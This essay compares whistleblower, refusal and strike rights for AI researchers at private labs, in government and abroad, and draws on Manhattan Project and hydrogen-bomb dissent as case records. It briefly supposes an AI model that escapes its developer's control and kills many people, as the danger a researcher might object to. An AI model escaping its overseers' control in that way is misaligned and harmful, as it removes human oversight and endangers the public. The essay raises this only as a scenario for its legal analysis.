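The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give AI workers outside government a right close to the one civil servants have. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who warn a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

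The last item is slightly narrower than it looks, because a researcher would have to reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company is handling it badly. A lab that had held meetings about the danger would argue that it had responded. Still, the item goes well beyond what most private employees have now.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won would get their jobs back, double their lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not insist on private arbitration first.

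The bill doesn't protect a researcher who goes to the press or refuses a task. It probably doesn't protect civil servants either, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government. If a lab were nationalized, its staff could therefore lose the bill's protection and have only the older federal statutes to rely on.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed that the bill of that name had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. But 22 groups had written in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, the bill's main sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the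 whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote.

Republican senators have since blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it could weaken SB 53's protections before any federal replacement had been shown to work.

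### Telling the public

Unclassified government work has an advantage here. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the Transportation Security Administration planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money, and the agency later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect public disclosures that a "law" specifically prohibits, but the Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as a law, so an agency cannot remove the protection by writing a secrecy rule.

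Officials may still try to silence federal employees with non-disclosure agreements. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was weighing a drastic expansion of these agreements at federal agencies. The 2012 amendment requires them to state that whistleblower rights override them, but an employee who has just signed one might be reluctant to rely on those rights.

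Disclosing information can become a crime once it is classified. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison on each count for giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it. Courts have not accepted the defense that a disclosure served the public. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by restricting nuclear weapon design information from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government.

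No comparable law covers AI. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so they normally can't classify a private lab's own training results. Nationalization would let them do so. Disclosing those results, previously a breach of contract, could then become a felony even if the researcher, the model and the danger hadn't changed.

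The duty of secrecy also lasts after the job ends. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the agency review that his contract required. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take everything Snepp had earned from it.

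When employees of a private company disclose its information publicly, the company can sue them for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, or threaten to take away their shares, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements until 2024. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. His account led to several federal inquiries. Katyal proposes whistleblower protection to counter trade secrecy. A 2016 federal statute already provides some protection by giving immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to newspapers or reports of dangers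 that are legal.

### Refusing a task, and striking

The law protects refusal less than speech almost everywhere. A civil servant may refuse an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation. California gives private employees a similar right to refuse to take part in illegal activity. Neither rule protects a researcher who refuses to run a lawful experiment because they think it is reckless.

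New York's labor law protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. On this point, an AI researcher in a New York office has a stronger right than most federal employees, so public workers are not always better off.

A less well-known counterexample from the state side is the Energy Department's rule protecting contractor employees at its sites who refuse work because they reasonably fear serious injury to themselves, colleagues or the public. They must normally ask the contractor to fix the problem first. The rule is better suited to physical hazards, such as a leaking valve, than to an AI training run, but it shows that a government can give weapons laboratory staff a right to refuse dangerous work.

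Other contractors' staff may soon gain a narrower right. Current law protects them for disclosing misconduct, and a bill would also protect them for refusing unlawful orders, according to Congress Docket. A later version, S. 4631, would protect refusal only where obeying would break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant (congress.wiki, 2026). The Senate passed it in May 2026. The House debated it on 30 November and seemed to approve it by voice, but the chair postponed the vote after a member pointed out that too few representatives were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

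Federal employees may not strike, and those who do can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year and a day. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had walked out. Contractor staff generally can strike under ordinary labor law, although the president can seek a court order to suspend a strike that threatens national health or safety. President Truman first used that power in 1948, in a dispute at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory.

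Private researchers can strike too, but a company may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. Labor law generally does not protect a partial strike, in which staff stay at work but decline some of their duties, and refusing a single task together would usually count as one. A full walkout would often be legally safer, provided the strikers could connect it to their working conditions.

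### Leaving, and losing the right to return

California voids nearly all non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco lab and immediately join its rival. Trade-secret law still prohibits them from taking code or confidential results. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, so the rules still vary by state. New York gives researchers the best right of any state to refuse a dangerous task, but its courts have traditionally enforced reasonable non-competes, so researchers there are less free than those in California to quit and work for someone else.

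Civil servants can resign as freely as anyone. But those whose skills are useful mainly in work that requires a security clearance may have trouble finding another job, because the government controls who can work for any employer in that field.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure in denying a security clearance, but not whether the denial was right. Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and a history of drinking. Egan was not a whistleblower, but in 2000 an appeals court applied the same reasoning to an employee who claimed that an agency had suspended his clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing.

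Later rules forbid retaliation through clearances, and employees can appeal inside the executive branch, but no outside judge yet has a clear power to decide whether a clearance decision was a pretext for retaliation. For a physicist such as Oppenheimer, or an AI researcher in a classified national project, losing a clearance is worse than losing a job because it also rules out most of the other jobs they could take. A private lab has no comparable power over its former staff in California.

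### How much of this is American

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law would give its staff more protection than the law in most of the United States. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger. The danger need not be illegal. A dismissal claim requires no minimum length of service, and compensation is not capped. The act also protects some disclosures to the press, if going public was reasonable in the circumstances and the worker either had already raised the matter with the employer or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

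Much would depend on the word "likely", which has meant "more probable than not" in British case law on this act. An employment tribunal might well accept that a model is dangerous if it has already helped someone plan an attack, but it might not accept a 5 percent chance of disaster from a model that nobody has trained yet.

British staff can also strike after a formal ballot, and British law gives more protection to action short of a strike than American law does. The dispute must be mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or discipline, so a ballot purely about military customers would be open to challenge. The hidden "research strikes" that DeepMind union members have discussed would get no protection without a ballot, and holding one would reveal the plan.

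The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules. Bommasani and colleagues note that the AI Act builds on this directive. Since August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so a researcher in Paris who thinks a lab has ignored a serious danger can often describe this as a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if the danger is imminent or official channels have failed. The AI Act does not cover systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the directive does not override rules on classified information.

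Most British civil servants may strike, which suggests that state ownership does not require the American strike ban. The exception for secret work seems harder to avoid, since Britain's whistleblower law excludes intelligence staff and its Official Secrets Act allows no general public-interest defense.

### One training run, three employers

Suppose a researcher believes a planned training run has a 5 percent chance of producing a model that escapes its developer's control and kills many people. Colleagues put the chance far below 1 percent. The run breaks no law and follows the lab's published safety framework. This is an ordinary situation in frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) observed that any US firm could at that time legally train any model while "accepting any level of risk". State laws have since added duties to publish and report, but they still don't require developers to get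 permission for a training run.

At a private lab in San Francisco, a researcher's legal protection depends on their job. If they work on catastrophic risk, SB 53 probably protects a warning to a manager or the attorney general, as long as they have reasonable cause to think the danger is specific and substantial. If they work on training efficiency, SB 53 does not apply, and California's general whistleblower law does not help if nothing illegal has happened. The federal contractor statute might help if the lab sells to the government and a court interprets the statute broadly. No statute clearly protects refusing to start a training run or giving details of the danger to a newspaper. The researcher can resign, join a competitor and say in general terms that the former employer is reckless, as long as no enforceable agreement forbids it.

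If the same researcher were a civil servant on an unclassified project, their job description would matter much less. They could warn a supervisor, a member of Congress or a reporter, and claim protection for all three by citing a substantial and specific danger. The agency would argue that the danger is speculative and that starting the run was a lawful policy decision. Under the *Chambers* test, the severity of the harm favors the researcher and the 5 percent estimate favors the agency, particularly if most experts disagree with the estimate. Refusing to take part would be insubordination. The civil servant is therefore better protected than the private researcher when speaking, especially in public, but no better protected when refusing.

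If the project is classified, the researcher may discuss it only with cleared people. In an ordinary agency, they can go to an inspector general, and they can take some classified information to Congress if it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. In an intelligence agency, their options are more limited, and officials might dismiss the warning as a difference of opinion on policy. If the agency suspends the researcher's clearance, an outside judge is unlikely to examine its reasons. The researcher can still resign, but they could go to prison for telling the public what was wrong with the run.

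The California report's claim is true of the unclassified project and mostly false of the classified one. Officials would probably classify a nationalized project, because one of the main arguments for nationalization is that it would keep models and methods from foreign spies. Researchers would then formally gain civil servants' protections but lose the right to tell the public, which is where those protections are most clearly stronger than the private sector's.

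Soft nationalization could have the same result without changing anyone's employer. The Espionage Act would cover the results of classified government tests at the San Francisco lab, and the lab's staff would still be at-will employees. Under all of these arrangements, the law at best protects the person who gives the warning, and it does not require anyone to delay the run.

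## Case records: the Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

Manhattan Project archives show in detail who received a scientist's objection, who delayed it and what officials wrote to each other about its author. They are much less useful for judging how often objections succeed, because people who kept their doubts to themselves, or whom a colleague talked out of acting, left few records. Signature counts omit people like Lilli Hornig, a Los Alamos chemist who heard about a petition against using the bomb. She thought it was a good idea but believed the military had already decided, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

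The Army took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapon. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, known as the Met Lab, worked out how to produce plutonium, and Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran a pilot plant. Most of the scientists who objected wanted a say in how the government would use the bomb, and few wanted to shut down any of this work.

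### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Late that year it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

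Rotblat gave more detail in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. James Chadwick, who headed the British team, had told him the news about Germany in October 1944. Rotblat also recalled a milder version of Groves's remark, in which subduing the Soviets was only one purpose of the project.

When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months, but he could easily disprove the dates and places they had recorded, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom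 he had left in Poland. A box containing Rotblat's research notes and letters disappeared from a train to New York before he sailed on Christmas Eve.

Security officials let Rotblat go but stopped him from turning his departure into a public warning like Jacob Coxon's. Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing his real reason for leaving, and the public did not learn it for 40 years. Nothing suggests that his absence slowed the work.

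Rotblat's account may also be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Chadwick's side partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, where their old boss was a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify the dispute by removing all non-British members from the team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, noted in a comment on the post that Rotblat stayed for some eight months after the dinner that shocked him.

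Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than in the 1985 essay, though "no less noble". Chadwick, his superior, also wanted him back in Liverpool to rebuild its physics department. Most likely, Rotblat wanted to leave and Chadwick had reasons to help. His case is therefore weak evidence that scientists could freely leave a wartime weapons program, since someone whose departure was inconvenient might have had a harder time.

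Rotblat also described why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the time to debate its use was after the test. That left them three weeks, because the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, were content to let someone else decide.

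### The Franck Report

In spring 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its Scientific Panel had four physicists: J. Robert Oppenheimer (director of Los Alamos), Arthur Compton (head of the Chicago work), Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

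Compton told senior staff in Chicago about the committee, but historians disagree about whether he told them what it had decided. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that he reported the committee's conclusions, while Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks he probably withheld them. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists thought the question was still open when they objected, but the committee had already made its recommendation.

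Seven Manhattan Project scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, finished *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945. They argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Controlling the supply of uranium wouldn't work either, they wrote, since the Soviet Union probably had its own. They expected an arms race unless countries agreed on international control, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other governments less willing to trust American promises. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island.

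They also argued that if no agreement was likely, the United States should reveal the bomb as late as possible, to delay the arms race and lengthen its own lead. By this argument, even an official who expected international control to fail had a reason to hesitate.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, and arguing that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what a future war would bring. In fact, Franck and his colleagues had weighed the saving of American lives and concluded that the loss of trust might outweigh it. They had also proposed a demonstration meant to warn the world.

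On June 16, 1945, the Scientific Panel reported that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though it acknowledged that scientists on the project disagreed. Four days earlier, Arthur Compton had delivered the Franck Report, which objected to a surprise atomic attack on Japan, to Secretary of War Henry Stimson's office with a memo criticizing it. Compton then helped to judge the objection as a member of the panel. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, later remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

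### What 150 scientists chose

In July 1945 Compton asked for a poll of the Met Lab's scientists. Section chiefs showed the questions, marked "Secret", to members of their groups, who each put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945). His memo dates the vote to "Thursday" 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, and historians usually give Thursday 12 July.

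| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost in Allied or American troops | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
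| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite these results as support. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's day-to-day administration under Groves, later added the first two rows and wrote that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third rows and reported that 72 percent favored a demonstration first.

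The poll's interpretation depends on the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan", a phrase nobody defined. Some may have pictured an attack on a military base, others an explosion that would harm few people. But the government gave Japan neither a demonstration nor a specific warning about the bomb, and 127 of the 150 voters (85 percent) had chosen something other than the first option. Because the poll was secret, the voters had no way to correct a superior who misread it in a letter to Washington.

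### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Met Lab, had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade President Roosevelt to support atomic research. By summer 1945 he wanted scientists to state their moral objections directly to the president. In its first circulated version, dated 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked President Truman to rule out their use in the present phase of the war. Szilard later softened the petition to attract more signatures.

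The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

Published counts of the signatures on the Szilard petition differ, partly because several texts were circulating at once. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, examined the originals in the National Archives after finding that an exhibition there had left out the Oak Ridge signers (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

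| Text | Signatures | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago draft, 3 July | 59 | No atomic bombs in the present phase of the war |
| Petition dated 13 July | 18 | Essentially the same message, in Gest's judgment |
| Final Chicago version, 17 July | 70, including Szilard | No use unless Japan knew the detailed terms and refused them |
| Clinton Laboratories version, Oak Ridge | At least 67 | Describe and demonstrate the bomb first, then allow Japan to surrender |

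Szilard told Compton that 67 people had signed the final Chicago version, and Gest also counted 67. Other accounts give 68 or 69. The full list has 70 names, so the figure of 69 probably leaves out Szilard. For Oak Ridge, the writer Peter Wyden reported 88 signatures, but Gest found 67. The last three rows total 155 people, or 152 with Gest's lower count for Chicago. The total excludes the 59 signatures on the first draft because Szilard never submitted it and many of those people probably signed the later version.

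The physicist Eugene Wigner had brought the petition to Oak Ridge. Military authorities there stopped it from circulating, on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb was nearly ready. This was a real secret, but the secrecy rule left scientists unable to discuss how to use the weapon while discussion could still matter.

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. Colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope to be opened only by the person authorized to open the president's mail. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. The same day, the Army ordered the first bomb to be dropped as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves's office delivered the petition to Stimson's office on 1 August, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file.

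Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", which he thought would help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. Stimson's office decided not to forward them. Captain Gordon Arneson recorded the reasons in a memo of May 1946: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was abroad. The second reason was technically true, but the panel had rejected those views.

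After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition. He told the responsible officer that he intended to treat it as declassified, and soon heard that Groves wanted it marked "Secret" again. When Szilard asked why, an officer replied in a three-page letter, also stamped "Secret". The officer supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissent in the project that might have slowed its work, a reason unrelated to how to build a bomb.

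According to a stamp on Szilard's copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the Atomic Energy Commission canceled that copy's classification in July 1957. Gest dates the petition's official declassification to September 1958. Officials had kept the petition out of public debate for about 12 years.

### Would Truman have listened?

Szilard's petition came too late to influence the Interim Committee's main recommendation, which the committee had made a month before his first draft. Truman had left for the Potsdam conference in Germany before the final version was ready, and Groves then delayed the petition for most of the time that remained. On this account, an earlier petition might have changed something if it had reached the president. Gest never expected the petition to stop the bomb, but he still found it lamentable that officials had kept it from Truman.

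The scientists were partly responsible for the delay. In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard urged the government to speed up work on the bomb because he thought the public would not understand its power unless it was used in the war. Like many of his colleagues, he turned against using it as the danger from Germany faded. He tried to reach Roosevelt in March 1945 with help from Albert Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk.

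The historian Barton Bernstein thinks that by 1945 an objection could not have reversed the project's momentum. The best evidence for this view comes from scientists who reached senior leaders. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill about an arms race. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, Churchill reacted angrily, and the two leaders later signed a document rejecting Bohr's proposal to share information with other countries. In spring 1945, Szilard met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

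Ralph Bard, undersecretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, came closest to testing what Truman would have done. He dissented from using the bomb without warning, then resigned. He later met with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman replied that he had considered the invasion question carefully. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford later wrote that the president had also considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough.

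Even Szilard's condition might not have prevented the attack. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government did not accept them. An official who wanted to use the bomb could have claimed that the United States had met the petition's main demand, though Szilard could have replied that the terms lacked detail and did not mention the emperor's future.

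Truman would therefore probably have rejected the petition if he had read it. But the scientists had tried only persuasion. A large group at Los Alamos could have refused to continue when Germany's defeat became certain, but none did, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded. Szilard himself thought his chances were small. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that he also wanted to put scientists' moral opposition on record. Secrecy hurt that aim far more than it hurt the effort to persuade Truman, because the public couldn't read the petition while it was classified.

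### Why Chicago objected more than Los Alamos

The government owned the work at both the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories, and universities ran both under contract, so ownership cannot explain why scientists at Chicago produced a report and a petition while those at Los Alamos produced neither.

Byers attributes much of the difference between the two laboratories to workload. The Met Lab had largely solved its main problems by 1944, so its scientists had time to think about the postwar world, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble a bomb for the July 1945 test. The physicist Richard Feynman later said, with some regret, that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

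Leadership also affected scientists' ability to object. In Chicago, Szilard and Franck were senior scientists, and Compton forwarded their papers and commissioned the poll even though he disagreed with them. Oppenheimer discouraged the debate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent the petition to the physicist Edward Teller there. According to Teller, Oppenheimer said that scientists knew too little about political pressure and had no business meddling in it. Teller did not circulate the petition, and later said he was "ashamed" that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

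Some accounts say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found that he only dissuaded Teller. The historian Martin Sherwin doubts that Teller needed much persuading, since there is evidence that they agreed at the time. Teller also had reasons to blame Oppenheimer after they became enemies. Still, Oppenheimer's advice to Teller was one-sided, because a few weeks earlier he had advised the government, as a member of the Scientific Panel, to use the bomb. He lost his security clearance nine years later.

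Information is harder to assess. Compartmentalization meant that many workers elsewhere in the project did not know they were making a bomb, so they were in no position to sign a petition about it. Los Alamos scientists did know, but they lacked contact with the argument in Chicago, especially after the authorities suddenly prohibited telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. Rotblat remembered evenings at Los Alamos when about 20 colleagues discussed the future of Germany and the Far East but tended to avoid the bomb.

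The Army ordered younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in groups of two or three. They held seminars anyway, at first without knowing that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions.

Chicago's scientists had time to debate the bomb because most of their part was finished, but this also reduced their leverage, since a strike there in June 1945 would have delayed little. The people at Los Alamos could still have delayed the bomb, but they were the busiest. A similar pattern could arise in an AI project if staff who have finished their work on a model hold the debate while the team preparing its release is too busy to join in.

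### What objecting cost

Szilard assured colleagues in his letter of 4 July that they could speak out without risking life or liberty, although they might incur the "displeasure" of those in charge. The same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. The letters appear in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, a collection by the researcher Gene Dannen, who explains that any secret Szilard had revealed could have supported an Espionage Act charge. Cherwell replied that Szilard had refused to discuss even a point from their earlier work together at Oxford.

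Groves had already considered having Szilard detained. In October 1942 Compton tried to move Szilard out of the Chicago project and worried that he might leave altogether. Groves then drafted a letter for the secretary of war to sign, asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces the letter. Groves never sent it, which the Department of Energy's history attributes to a hasty telegram from Compton, who reached an agreement that kept Szilard in the project.

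As Hirschman's theory predicts, the possibility that Szilard would leave helped him keep his place. It also led Groves to consider detaining him, because Szilard would take secrets with him. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, had described the general approach in February 1942. When in doubt about a scientist, he preferred to employ the person under an oath rather than leave them "entirely without control". A private lab does not have the option of detention, since it cannot ask the attorney general to intern a researcher who leaves.

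Groves had agents follow Szilard at times during the war. In June 1943 security officials recommended stopping, but Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". Dannen adds that agents repeatedly searched Szilard's rooms without warrants and monitored his mail and telephone calls, but they never found a crime. Szilard and Rotblat were both foreign-born, which made such treatment easier to justify. Groves also considered interning Hans Halban, a physicist from the French atomic program.

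After Japan surrendered, Nichols warned Szilard in writing that wartime limits on releasing information remained in force and that the Espionage Act still applied. In 1946 Szilard failed to get a position at the new Argonne National Laboratory, largely because of Groves's influence, and became a professor of biophysics instead.

Less is known about what happened to the other signers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says, without giving numbers, that few continued in weapons work because many could not get clearances and others did not want to make weapons. In about 1945 and 1946, officials drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the dates alone don't prove it, because so many people left as the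 wartime project shrank. Some objectors did very well. Glenn Seaborg, who signed the Franck Report, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for ten years.

In November 1946, Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty because the project needed their knowledge. Now he saw no reason to keep them. Lilienthal answered that Groves himself had kept many of them on well after Hiroshima. The exchange suggests that being hard to replace protected a scientist only until the urgent work was done.

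### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Scientists from the project had far more success in a dispute over how to govern atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have given broad powers to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee planned to finish its hearings in one day.

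Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos feared permanent military influence over their research. This time they could say so publicly. They formed associations that joined in a national federation, wrote to newspapers and lobbied members of Congress. After protests, May reopened the hearings for a day, and Szilard testified against the bill. Truman withdrew his initial support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946. The act gave control to a full-time civilian commission.

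Several people took the same sides over the May-Johnson bill as they had over the Franck Report a few months earlier. Groves supported the bill, and so did Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence from the Scientific Panel. Their endorsement had helped defeat the Franck Report, but it could not settle a question that Congress was debating openly. The scientists who opposed the bill also had ten months instead of a few weeks, and allies among senators and White House officials who had their own reasons to oppose the War Department. The change in secrecy was therefore important, but it was not the only change.

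They could also criticize the bill without revealing secrets, because it had been published. In July 1945, by contrast, asking the public whether the government should use an atomic bomb would have revealed that it had one. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that wartime censorship of the press was voluntary. Even so, scientists who gave newspapers secrets risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

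The Chicago group continued to speak independently after the bill failed. Members of the group behind the Franck Report helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973. In January 1946 he asked the government to declassify the Franck Report. Officials agreed on the condition that he cut some passages, and the *Bulletin* published the censored text that May, nearly a year after Franck took the original to Washington.

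The scientists did not get everything they wanted from the new law. Military officers kept a formal role through a liaison committee, and after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress added secrecy rules that allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic information with intent to injure the United States. The campaign had changed who controlled the work but had not tried to end it, and the new commission continued to make bombs.

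## Case records: state weapons programs after 1945

The 1946 law that put civilians in charge of American nuclear weapons also gave scientists an official way to advise the government. The president appointed nine outside experts to a General Advisory Committee, which advised the new Atomic Energy Commission on technical questions. Szilard's petition had ended up in a secret file, but the committee wrote directly to the commissioners. Soviet scientists also worked for the state but had no equivalent, so the difference between the two countries came from their regimes, not from who owned the weapons programs.

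### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Edward Teller and other physicists urged the United States to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers for their view, and eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting.

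All eight committee members opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. It warned that adding deuterium would make a working design more powerful almost without limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. The committee also argued that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet attack with its existing atomic bombs. The same report supported other weapons work and asked for more effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

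The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviets. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

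The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Military leaders and the most influential members of Congress on atomic matters wanted the program, and Truman sided with them. On 31 January 1950, after meeting with his three senior advisers for about seven minutes, he announced that work on the bomb would continue. The objectors lost even though they had reached the decision-makers in time, which the Chicago scientists never managed to do.

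They had also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The public learned of the Super anyway when Senator Edwin Johnson, who co-wrote the May-Johnson bill, mentioned it on television in November 1949. But the committee's reasoning stayed secret until the 1970s, so outsiders could not use it before Truman decided. Some physicists protested publicly after the decision. *The Early Years of Condensed Matter Physics at Illinois* (2014) records a 1951 open letter to Truman in which members of the University of Illinois physics department urged caution in developing and using the bomb.

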